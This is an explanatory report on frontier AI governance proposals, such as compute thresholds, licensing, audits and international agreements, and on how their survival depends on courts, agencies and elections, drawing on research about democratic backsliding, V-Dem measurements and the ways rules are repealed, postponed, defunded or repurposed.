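# AI governance proposals and their dependence on stable democratic institutions

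## The main proposals for governing AI and the institutions they need

AI governance is the body of laws, agencies, standards and agreements through which governments and companies try to influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most proposals since 2023 concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies can afford to build. These proposals respond to concerns about biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. They differ mainly in whether governments should act on chips, the release of models, companies' own safety work or relations between states. Each proposal is a kind of rule, and a rule has no effect until someone writes it, funds it, applies it and defends it against people who would rather ignore it. Whether a proposal is technically sound is therefore a separate question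 from how much it depends on working courts, agencies and elections.

### Four families of proposal

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and finished models, which are easy to copy. Chips are physical, so sellers can refuse to ship them and inspectors can count them. Large clusters draw enough power for outsiders to notice, and some manufacturing steps have a single supplier. The paper estimates that data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so controls on them need not affect laptops. Its milder tools include reports from cloud companies on very large training runs, and its drastic ones include hardware that an authority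 can restrict remotely. Governments also use computing power as a threshold that triggers other duties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) attributes this approach to the fact that regulators often learn what a model can do only after the company has trained it. The threshold is a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and renting enough computing power for 10^26 of them cost at least $100 million in early 2024. A fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, since each year it takes fewer operations to reach the same ability.

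A licensing rule forbids a company to train, release or export a model without official permission, much as a drug maker may not sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) considered requiring permission before wide release and before training. They included training because unreleased models can be stolen and companies often use models internally before releasing them. They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, and they left open which agency should grant them. Influential people supported licensing at the time, and *Certified Safe* (2024) collects Senate testimony in its favour from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. Politics has since changed, and by June 2026 the most demanding American state bills had failed while modest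 ones had become law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS.

An audit regime requires developers to let outsiders examine their models or safety practices and report on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), written by a group from more than two dozen organisations, proposes such audits for the leading companies. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, included a version in its Advanced AI Framework. Within six months of a law's passage, each large developer would have to engage an evaluator with no financial stake in it, show that evaluator the unredacted risk reports, and accept a published review. An audit does not by itself stop a release, and the proposals differ on what should follow a bad result. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security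 and Technology, 2026), a commentary on a plan from OpenAI, notes that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release, while Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse one.

International agreements bind states rather than companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the most demanding. A council led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a threshold several 2025 models had already crossed, and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors have to find the chips before they can check much else, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025)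 treats locating them as a separate policy goal. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they suggest reaching it in stages.

### The chain of institutions behind a rule

Legislatures write AI rules and, just as importantly, update them. A rule's computing threshold determines which developers it covers. CSIS reported that in May 2026 three known models exceeded 10^26 operations, the threshold in the main American state laws, and about fifteen more fell between that and the European threshold of 10^25. Sastry and colleagues recommend that regulators review such thresholds at least once a year. If the legislature stops working, either the old threshold stays in place while dangerous models fall below it, or the executive governs by decrees that the next executive cancels.

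An agency enforces the rule by receiving reports, judging tests and ordering halts. Without it, the duties are only advisory. A weak agency may be little better than none. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise depends on companies for information, which makes it vulnerable to capture, meaning control by the industry it regulates or by a ruling party.

An agency's budget pays for the few engineers who can tell a real safety test from a staged one. Cutting that budget is probably the least conspicuous way to disable a rule, because the agency loses those engineers but keeps its name and powers.

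Courts make AI developers obey the regulator and make the regulator obey the law. If a country loses working courts, companies may defy the regulator, or the regulator may punish whomever it likes.

A free press and a political opposition expose abuse, but much of the information they need comes from inside the companies and agencies, so exposure also depends on protecting whistleblowers. Without that protection, a waiver for a favoured company can last for years because the people who know about it gain by keeping quiet.

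Elections let voters replace officials who fail. They also give everyone earlier in the chain of oversight a reason to do their job, because a minister who underfunds the regulator can expect to lose office after an accident. A later budget can restore funding and a legislature can fill a gap in a statute, but once the government no longer fears losing elections, all these repairs depend on its goodwill. Democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders gradually weaken the checks that democracy needs, is therefore a different sort of problem from an ordinary lost election.

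### One law, one refusal, several endings

Suppose a country passes a law requiring developers to have an approved laboratory check whether any model above a certain size helps people make biological weapons. They must do this before releasing the model and file the result with a safety agency. A developer called Halden announces a new model but refuses to have it tested, arguing that it is only an update of one that passed last year. The agency orders Halden to hold the release, and Halden sues.

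If every institution does its job, the dispute is settled routinely. A judge hears the case within weeks and leaves the halt in force in the meantime. The agency has to give reasons, and its engineers show that the "update" took more computing than the original model. The judge rules for the agency, and Halden runs the test. The laboratory finds a weakness, and Halden repairs it and releases the model two months late. A journalist covers the dispute, an opposition member asks why the law never defined an update, and the legislature adds a definition. The institutions would also have worked if the judge had ruled for Halden because the agency misread the statute. The agency would have lifted its order, and the legislature could have changed the law if it disliked the result.

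If the head of government dismisses the agency's head the day after the halt, the successor can withdraw the order. Halden then drops its suit, and the court has no dispute left to decide. The duty to test is still in the statute, and a person reading it would not know that the duty is no longer enforced. Alternatively, the successor could keep the order against Halden and waive the test for a competitor whose owner supports the governing party. That is harder to notice because the agency still appears to be enforcing the law. In both cases, reporters can still uncover what happened and voters can still remove the government. The outcome also depends on whether the law lets a state prosecutor or an injured citizen sue to enforce the duty, since they could still do so after the dismissal.

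In the last version the agency's head stays, the court rules for Halden, and the government ignores the ruling. It tells cloud companies to keep the model offline, and they comply because they need its favour, so Halden cannot use the judgment it won. Every other developer learns that the safety law means whatever ministers want, and that companies benefit from pleasing them on matters far from safety. Halden could also be the one to disobey, releasing the model after the court upholds the halt, while the police have instructions to do nothing. Courts depend on other officials to carry out their orders. The wording of the law is identical in every one of these endings, so no one can predict the outcome from its text alone.

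### What it means to assume an institution

Almost any proposal looks naive beside a collapsing state, so the charge that it "assumes" stable institutions needs a test. For each link in the chain, the text of a proposal can do one of three things:

- It names the institution, for instance by giving developers a right of appeal to a court.
- It is silent about an institution that it needs, for instance by imposing fines without a word on what protects the people who collect them.
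- It provides for the institution's failure, by laying down what happens if the agency does not act, the court does not rule or the government turns hostile.

A proposal quietly assumes an institution only when it depends on that institution without mentioning it. A proposal that names a court makes its dependence on courts explicit, though it still fails if officials ignore the courts. The same proposal can be explicit about some of the institutions it needs and silent about others. Silence is not always a fault, since a paper on counting chips cannot also set out a system of government.

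Anthropic's framework describes the role of the courts in detail. In one option, the agency can impose remedies only by bringing a lawsuit, and developers get fast judicial review. The framework also provides for failure in two places. An emergency measure lapses after a set period if no court upholds it, and the states keep full power to legislate until Congress passes a strong law. But the part on developers' obligations does not address what happens if the agency's head is dismissed or the government ignores a judgment, the two events that undid the law in the Halden case. Some of the bodies the framework names also do not exist yet. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no mature body of independent evaluators, and the Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar criticism of most of what OpenAI's plan relies on.

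Sastry and colleagues describe the people who would use their tools as "(ideally legitimate) authorities" and warn that central control over chips could help a government suppress dissent. Their safeguards include judicial review, inspectors general and public reports. Most of these are part of the government they are meant to restrain, so they are institutions the proposal depends on and do not provide for institutional failure. One exception is hardware that would tell a regulator only whether a computation complied, perhaps in a single bit, which would limit what any government could learn. Controls on the chip itself still face political difficulties. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the mechanisms that verify and enforce best also raise the most severe political objections.

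The draft by Scher and colleagues allows for bad faith between states, since its inspections are designed on the assumption that each side will suspect the other of hiding chips. It gives less attention to governments acting in bad faith towards their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarians could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but argue that an unchecked race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They mention narrow legal authority, multilateral controls and transparency as likely safeguards. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) addresses the domestic problem by modelling what happens to automated compliance systems after power changes hands. It concludes that the standard, reusable checks that make oversight efficient can also help insiders learn how to erode it while formally complying, which is a problem for audit regimes.

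### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, built mainly around published safety plans. President Trump's administration has opposed such laws, and an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court. The administration's own scheme for government access to models before release, dating from June 2026, is voluntary. But that same month, according to CSIS, the administration used an export-control directive to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Congress did not write export-control powers for AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department partly restored access to Mythos 5 after two weeks of negotiation with Anthropic.

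Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across both chambers of Congress by September. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would displace state rules on model development for three years. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged strong legislation much more likely after the Democrats' sweeping win in November's midterm elections. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, urged the party not to wait for the 2028 presidential election.

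The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest AI statute among Western governments. It requires developers of the largest models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The European AI Office can extend these duties to a smaller model that it considers dangerous. A voluntary Code of Practice explains the duties in more detail.

The United Kingdom has chosen to seek international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, with guardrails that include human control, openness about risks and independent checks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham explicitly wants "elected governments serving the public"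 to shape AI. But the compact needs other governments to sign, and Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reported in September that Trump rejects global AI rules.

China acted early, and since August 2023 it has required companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of swaying opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which also polices political content. The Communist Party directs the courts there and faces no competitive national election. Prior approval of AI services can evidently operate without independent courts or competitive elections, but a Chinese developer in Halden's position could not bring a case before an independent judge.

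## Elections lost, democratic backsliding, regime change and capture

Most of the political events that can undo an AI rule fall into four categories: ordinary turnover, democratic backsliding, regime change and capture. A proposal that withstands one may have no defence against another. For example, a minister who withdraws the halt on Halden's model may have just won a fair election after promising to do so, or may belong to a government that no longer expects to lose an election. The immediate effect on Halden is the same, but after ten years voters in the first country will have had at least two chances to bring the halt back.

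### Four disruptions

Ordinary turnover is a change of government through a fair election that leaves courts and agencies intact. The new majority may repeal its predecessor's laws, cancel its decrees, cut budgets and fill the posts that the law reserves for political appointees. But the losers keep their party, their newspapers and their access to the courts, and the votes at the next election will be counted honestly.

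In democratic backsliding, elected leaders gradually weaken the checks and fair competition that democracy needs. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo gave the term its usual meaning in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). In one common form, which Bermeo called executive aggrandizement, "elected executives weaken checks on executive power" step by step, usually by legal means. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman's *Backsliding* (2021) describes how this proceeds. Politics first polarizes into two hostile camps. A leader who exploits the division then wins both the executive and a compliant majority in the legislature. The leader then moves in small steps, each of them arguable, which divides the opposition and keeps it off balance.

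*Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2025) describes a timing problem that begins before such a leader takes office. While an illiberal party is still far from power, other parties have many possible partners for blocking it but little reason to unite, because the threat is unclear. Once the threat is clear, the illiberal party has more to offer potential allies, and its opponents have fewer ways to keep it out. An AI regulator would face a similar problem. Merging it with another agency, changing whom it reports to or ending a board member's term early looks like routine administration, and few people will go to court over any one of these changes.

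Regime change is the replacement of the basic rules by which a state is governed, through a coup, a revolution, a collapse or completed backsliding. Unlike a coup, completed backsliding often has no clear date, so scholars have to decide afterwards when the regime changed. The V-Dem project, based at the University of Gothenburg, scores the world's political systems every year and classes Hungary as an electoral autocracy from 2018 onwards, meaning that it still holds multiparty elections but without enough freedom or fairness to count as democratic. Hungary had no coup that year, and Viktor Orbán had been prime minister since 2010.

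A public body is captured when an interest it should regulate, or a ruling party, controls it against its public purpose. Capture happens to a single institution, whereas backsliding and regime change happen to a state. An industry can capture its regulator in a healthy democracy, and a ruling party can capture agencies one after another as its method of backsliding. In Slovakia, Robert Fico's government took direct control of law enforcement in 2024, closed the Special Prosecutor's Office and effectively took over the public broadcasters, according to *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's yearly survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

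### Hard cases

Most of the cases can be told apart by whether people who object to the change can still reverse it through an election, a court or the legislature, though some real events are harder to classify.

In 2025 President Trump dismissed inspectors general across at least 17 American agencies, and more than 300,000 federal employees left the government. Dismissing the inspectors general is backsliding even if a court later upholds every dismissal, because their job is to find and report misconduct inside the executive, and without them Congress, the courts and voters can learn less about everything else it does. The staff cuts alone don't show backsliding, since a party may win a fair election on a promise to shrink the state.

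South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol attempted an abrupt regime change in December 2024 by declaring martial law, and failed. Nord and colleagues count the country's defence of its democracy in 2025 as good news and consider South Korea close to joining the countries that have reversed a democratic decline. A country can evidently keep its institutions working after its own president attempts a coup, while another can lose them without any dramatic event.

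Peru is an exception to the usual account of democratic backsliding, in which a strong executive leads it. The country has had seven presidents since its decline began in 2021, and voters directly elected only one of them to the post, so this was not ordinary electoral turnover. Some scholars describe the problem as authoritarianism by the legislature. A rule that protects an AI agency only against the president would be of little use where the congress is the threat.

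In Mexico, by contrast, the change took the form of more voting. The governing party, MORENA, introduced general elections for judges, which Nord and colleagues treat as a way of politicizing the courts. A party that already holds the executive and the legislature may well succeed in judicial elections too. A judge who owes the post to the governing party's voters has less freedom to rule against the government's regulator.

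Romania is probably the least clear case. Its Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election over alleged Russian interference, and the country voted again in 2025. The annulment could be an attack on democracy or a defence of it, depending on how good the evidence of interference was. Nord and colleagues date Romania's decline to 2021, well before the ruling, and record a small improvement with the repeat vote.

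### Populist governments

Populism is a style of politics in which a leader claims to speak for the true people against a corrupt elite. It can lead to any of the four disruptions or to none. Jair Bolsonaro, whom Nord and colleagues call a right-wing populist, lost Brazil's 2022 election and left office, and a court later convicted him over an attempted coup. Greece lost its status as a liberal democracy under Kyriakos Mitsotakis, a conventional centre-right prime minister. Whether a leader is populist is therefore a poor substitute for evidence of what the government does to courts and agencies.

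Still, populist leaders raise the risk on average. *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020 and compared each country's path with an estimate of how it would have fared without one. After 15 years, income per person was about 10% lower than the estimate. Judicial independence, press freedom and the quality of elections also tended to decline. The comparison is the study's weak point, because countries often elect populists when they are already in trouble, and statistical matching can't fully remove that difference.

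*A Costly Commitment* (2024), by Luca Bellodi, Massimo Morelli and Matia Vannoni, compares Italian towns where a populist narrowly won the mayoral election with towns where one narrowly lost. These towns are alike in most respects, so later differences are probably due to the mayor. Under populist mayors, towns repaid less of their debt and had cost overruns on more of their contracts. Turnover among top officials rose, mainly because mayors forced them out, and the share of officials with a postgraduate degree fell sharply. The paper's explanation is that populists make unconditional promises, which voters can easily check, and then treat experts who call a promise unworkable as obstacles.

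Findings from town halls may not apply to a national AI agency, and the method measures only places where the race was close. But this kind of staff loss is worrying for AI rules, which depend on a small number of technically trained officials whose job is largely to tell powerful people that something is unsafe. An agency could lose these officials after an entirely fair election, with the courts still open.

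### How V-Dem measures decline

V-Dem's estimates rest mainly on expert judgement. More than 4,200 scholars and other specialists answer detailed questions about countries they know, such as how far the government censors the press, or whether the legislature would investigate illegal conduct by the executive. Typically five to ten people answer each question for each year, usually on a scale from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. A statistical model then adjusts for the fact that some experts mark more harshly than others. The project combines the answers into indices from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers elections and the freedoms they depend on, and the Liberal Democracy Index adds civil liberties and the checks that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

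Nord and colleagues count a country as an "autocratizer" when its electoral index starts falling by at least 0.01 in a year and the total fall reaches 0.1. By that rule, 44 countries, home to 41% of the world's people, were in decline in 2025. Twenty-eight of them were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. Government censorship of the media worsened in 32 of the 44, more than any other indicator. Other declines matter more directly to a regulator. Public administration became less rigorous and impartial in 21 countries, the legislature's oversight of the executive weakened in 19, and laws became less transparent or their enforcement less predictable in 18.

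The Liberal Democracy Index for the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, a drop of 24%, and the country's rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179. Measured from 2023, when the score was 0.79, the drop is about 28%. Nord and colleagues call the 2025 decline the largest one-year drop in American history, and they now class the country as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal one. The score for legislative checks on the president fell most, from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for judicial checks fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues conclude that Congress is now unlikely to question or investigate illegal conduct by the executive.

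They also found that the electoral side of American democracy was largely unaffected. But V-Dem's experts re-score most election questions only in years with a national election, so the 2025 figure reflects the vote of November 2024, not what the administration did to elections afterwards. In March 2025 Trump signed an order requiring proof of citizenship for voter registration, though courts have blocked many parts of it. The Justice Department asked nearly every state for its voter lists and sued 24 that refused.

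### The dispute over measurement

Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, doubt that the world is becoming less democratic. They suspect that experts who constantly read about backsliding have begun to rate the same conduct more harshly. V-Dem's model can correct for an individual expert who is always harsh, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay constant. If all the experts become stricter together, the scores fall even though governments are behaving as before.

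Little and Meng collected facts that need little interpretation, mostly for 1980 to 2020. Ruling parties should lose less often if leaders are entrenching themselves, but the rate at which incumbents lose has been roughly flat since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have if anything shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. All 60 attempts came from authoritarian or hybrid regimes. The evidence on the press is mixed, as governments have jailed more journalists since about 2000 while murders of journalists have fallen since about 2008. Little and Meng accept that Hungary and Venezuela have backslid, but they object to the claim that democracy has declined on average worldwide.

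Freedom House, an American organisation that publishes its own yearly scores, replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that the two sides were counting different things. Its scores cover civil liberties as well as political competition, and it had recorded 17 years of gradual decline. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried a compromise, using easily observed features of each country to predict the scores that experts would give. This removes most of the effect of a shared change of mood among experts. They still found backsliding, but it began later and was milder than some of the original indices suggested.

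Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators wrote in a commentary printed with the 2026 report that some of its conclusions were overstated. The global average of the liberal index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 between 2024 and 2025, and in 175 of 179 countries the change was not statistically significant. The report's bleakest figures weight countries by population, so India and the United States account for much of them. The investigators also call the cut-offs between regime types arbitrary, but they do not dispute the American decline, which they describe as the big story of the year.

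The global average matters little for AI governance because only a few states host the leading developers, the chip industry and the agencies that would police them. The change measured in the United States is among the few large enough to stand out from the noise. Shared bias could still have inflated it, since few subjects have received more alarming coverage than the Trump administration. But some of the underlying facts can be counted. In 2025 the president signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. The direction of the change is therefore fairly certain, but its exact size depends on judgement.

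Little and Meng's measures mainly track whether ruling parties lose elections. Besides competitive elections, an AI regulator needs legislative oversight, an impartial civil service and predictable enforcement, which are hard to quantify. A country could do well on all of their electoral measures while its safety agency enforced the law only against the government's critics.

### How often countries recover

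The V-Dem Institute's January 2025 policy brief *U-turns* found that 54% of democracies have had no episode of backsliding since 1994. But of the 49 episodes in democracies since then whose outcome was known, 41 ended in autocracy. The share is lower in Kaufman's list, where 12 of 24 backsliding democracies became electoral autocracies, but that list includes countries whose decline was still under way and may yet go further.

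Many democracies that break down later recover. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) defines a turnaround as a decline in democracy that is closely followed by, and linked to, democratization. By the V-Dem Institute's count, such turnarounds restored democracy after 54% of the breakdowns since 1994. *Democracy Report 2026* gives a higher figure, with about 70% of all recent episodes reversed, but this includes countries that were not democracies to begin with, such as Thailand, which remained an autocracy throughout its episode. The 54% figure is therefore more useful for assessing AI governance proposals that depend on independent courts.

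Speed matters a great deal in reversing democratic decline. Successful reversals came on average about five years after the decline began, roughly one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy had returned to its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years. Independent courts, honest election authorities and a united opposition all seem to help, but legislatures have done very little to stop a decline already under way.

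In Poland, the Law and Justice party began weakening checks on its power in 2015, and a broad coalition under Donald Tusk defeated it in 2023, before democracy had broken down. The country's liberal index has since risen by 0.228, one of the largest current recoveries, but in 2025 it was still below its 2015 level. Tusk's government has found some of its predecessor's changes hard to undo. A government that respects the law cannot simply dismiss officials whom its predecessor appointed unlawfully, because it would have to use the methods it objects to. An AI agency captured by a ruling party may therefore remain captured for several years after voters remove that party.

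Hungary is a harder test, because its decline is the largest on V-Dem's list of current cases and has lasted well over ten years. Its April 2026 election came 16 years after Orbán took office. In such a system, even an opposition victory only begins a recovery, because the outgoing party's appointees remain in the courts, the prosecution service and the media authorities. Whether Hungary becomes the second exception to the ten-year pattern depends on what happens to those bodies over several years.

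Before the American midterms of November 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) warned of two threats to the vote: a bill requiring voters to show documentary proof of citizenship and an executive order narrowing birthright citizenship. It also predicted that losing a chamber of Congress would greatly obstruct the president's spending and legislation. The Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027. This is good evidence that those in power can still lose American elections, which is the test Little and Meng care about most. V-Dem has yet to score the election.

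The result does less to strengthen the checks that weakened most. A Democratic Congress can hold hearings, issue subpoenas, withhold funding and, in the Senate, reject nominees, so the score for legislative oversight should improve. But the president keeps the veto, the power to direct agencies and the final say on most enforcement until January 2029. The V-Dem Institute's finding about legislatures is another reason for caution. V-Dem dates the American decline from 2024, so the 2028 presidential election falls within the period in which most successful reversals have occurred.

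### The risk over the life of a rule

An AI rule written today may have to last for decades. If a democracy has the same chance *p* of starting to backslide each year, the chance that it gets through *T* years without doing so is (1 − *p*)^*T*. The chance that it starts to backslide at least once in that time is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

Two sources allow a rough estimate of *p*. *Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020) identified 96 episodes in democracies between 1900 and 2019, and its statistical model used 3,759 country-years of democracy. Dividing the episodes by the country-years gives about 2.6% a year. The V-Dem Institute's figure of 54% with no episode over 30 years implies about 2% a year.

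| Yearly chance of onset | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 26% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 45% |
| 2.6% | 23% | 41% | 55% |

Both estimates cover all democracies, including poor and recent ones, and the rate for long-established democracies is probably lower. Boese and colleagues found that higher income and stronger checks on the executive are both associated with a lower risk of onset, so 1% is a reasonable guess for a rich country with strong courts. That guess may be too low for some of the states that matter most, because earlier episodes raise the risk of another, and the United States has had two marked declines in a decade. *How democracies prevail*, the version of the study published in *Democratization* in 2021, also concluded that resistance to onset has weakened substantially since the end of the Cold War.

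The formula treats each year as independent, although declines come in waves that affect many countries at once. It also overstates the typical risk when countries differ. If half of all democracies had no risk and the other half had a yearly risk of 4%, the average yearly risk would be 2%. The formula would then predict that 33% of democracies would begin to backslide within 20 years, but only 28% would.

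The onset of democratic backsliding does not by itself destroy an AI rule. Some declines stop early, and a government busy subduing the press may leave a chip registry alone. But a recovery that takes five years comes late for AI. A licensing office that stopped working when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and took five years to recover would still not be working at the end of 2026, and would have missed every frontier model released in between.

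Ordinary electoral turnover is far more likely than democratic backsliding. Little and Meng cite research showing that incumbents lost about a third of elections in the 2000s. A governing party that faces those odds every four years has about an 87% chance of losing at least once in 20 years. Even at a 2% yearly risk, the chance of backsliding over the same period is about 33%. A rule that works only while the party that wrote it governs will therefore probably fail long before any backsliding occurs.

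## How rules end: repeal, neglect and use for other purposes

The durability of a rule is how long it stays in force and keeps serving its original purpose. A statute that a legislature repeals after two years is not durable. Neither is one that remains law for thirty years while nobody enforces it, or ministers enforce it only against their critics.

Governments undo rules in four main ways. They can repeal a rule or postpone the date it takes effect. They can also leave the text alone but withdraw the money and staff needed to enforce it, or keep both the text and the enforcement but use them for another purpose. Only repeal and postponement show up in the statute book.

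The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen sort such changes into similar types in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. In displacement, new rules replace old ones. In layering, a legislature adds new rules on top of those it cannot remove. In drift, a rule's text stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances change and nobody updates it. In conversion, people exploit a rule's ambiguity to make it serve new goals.

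The four ways of losing an AI rule closely but not exactly match these types of institutional change. Repeal is displacement, except that a government can repeal an AI rule without replacing it. Postponement is a minor form of layering, because it adds a new date to an existing duty. Repurposing is conversion. Starvation and drift both work through neglect, but drift can weaken a rule even when its agency is well funded. For example, a fixed computing threshold weakens as algorithms improve, however diligently officials apply it.

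Mahoney and Thelen expect the type of change to depend on how easily a rule's defenders can block its opponents and on how much discretion officials have in interpreting and enforcing the rule.

| | Officials have little discretion | Officials have wide discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can easily block change | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders cannot easily block change | Displacement | Conversion |

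On this scheme, a detailed AI statute in a country with a divided legislature should mostly acquire amendments. A statute that relies on vague phrases such as "unacceptable risk" is a candidate for conversion in a country where one party controls everything. The American evidence does not fit perfectly. Congress can block changes to the export-control statutes, but in June 2026 the administration still used its export-control powers to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Mahoney and Thelen reason that blocking power covers how officials apply a rule as well as its wording. But Congress can rarely stop a single directive in time, so wide discretion may be enough for an American president to convert a rule.

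Conversion can also make a weak law more effective. In 1964 Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission with deliberately weak powers. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly enough to produce one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes. If an AI law is loose enough for a hostile minister to misuse, a conscientious regulator could also extend it to dangers that its authors did not foresee.

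### Repeal: the American order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to require companies to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations and to hand over the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office.

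Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI without needing a vote in Congress or a court's permission. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the repeal. Three days after the revocation, he signed another order telling officials to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with his policy. This was ordinary turnover rather than democratic backsliding, because an election changed the government and the new government did what it had said it would do.

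Some of the order's contents outlived it. The Commerce Department's AI testing body continued under a new name, and the main state laws now use the 10^26 threshold. A technical choice can evidently survive the legal instrument that introduced it, especially when another legislature needs a number and can copy an existing one. But the duty to report to the federal government ended, and no state law can restore it.

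### Postponement: the European Union's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act is a statute, which is much harder to undo than an order. Apart from its duties on the largest general-purpose models, it places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those on AI built into regulated products from a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have applied.

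The European Commission's main argument for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Industry had also lobbied for more time. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then passed the change by the normal procedure. The duties were delayed by 12 to 16 months even though every institution the Act depends on was intact. The same amendment also extended the Act by adding a ban on AI "nudification" apps.

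Postponement can permanently exempt some systems, even though the duties remain in the text. For most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin to apply, the Act requires compliance only if the maker significantly changes the design, so a hiring tool that goes on sale in early 2027 may never have to meet them. Delay also weakens the next deadline, because companies that spent money to be ready on time have learned that slower competitors saved money by waiting.

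### Starvation and the limits of the statute book

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on scientific questions. In 1995 the new Republican majority stopped funding the office, and it closed. Congress never repealed the law that established it, so the office still exists on paper. Restoring it would require only an appropriation, but supporters have failed to win one for three decades.

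An AI regulator could be abolished, or it could survive with only a director, a website and a handful of lawyers. The second outcome is harder to study because most data on agencies record only whether they exist, and harder to campaign against because it doesn't happen in a single vote.

### How long agencies last

Most of the administrative agencies that the United States created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997, according to *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002), which tracked them using the government's own manual. The article gives the share as 62%, though its own count, 251 of 426, works out at 59%. Political scientists had long believed that government agencies almost never ended. Herbert Kaufman reported in 1976 that only 27 of the 421 American agencies he examined had ended, but his list left out those that had appeared and ended between his two dates,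 1923 and 1973, an omission that Lewis corrected.

Politics explained much of the loss. An agency was about 67% more likely to end in a given year if the president came from a different party from the one in office at its creation. The yearly risk was greatest, at more than three times as high, when one party had controlled both the presidency and Congress at the agency's creation and the other party now controlled both. Wars also more than doubled the risk, because presidents reorganise the government to fight them. An AI agency that one party creates alone would therefore probably be at greatest risk the first time the other party controls both the presidency and Congress.

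Sometimes an agency was abolished because of its expertise. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics had annoyed members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices and Southern conservatives with its survey of a Mississippi community. After Eisenhower took office, his agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and divided its work between two other bodies. A laboratory that tests AI models would be in a similar position, since its most useful findings would be the ones that powerful companies and their allies least wanted to hear.

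The pattern also appears outside the American system of separated powers. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies, which deliver government services at arm's length from ministers, between 1989 and 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, particularly those that attracted a lot of press attention. Agencies that missed performance targets were no more likely to be closed, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. A change of minister can therefore endanger an agency even without a change of government, and good performance gives it little protection.

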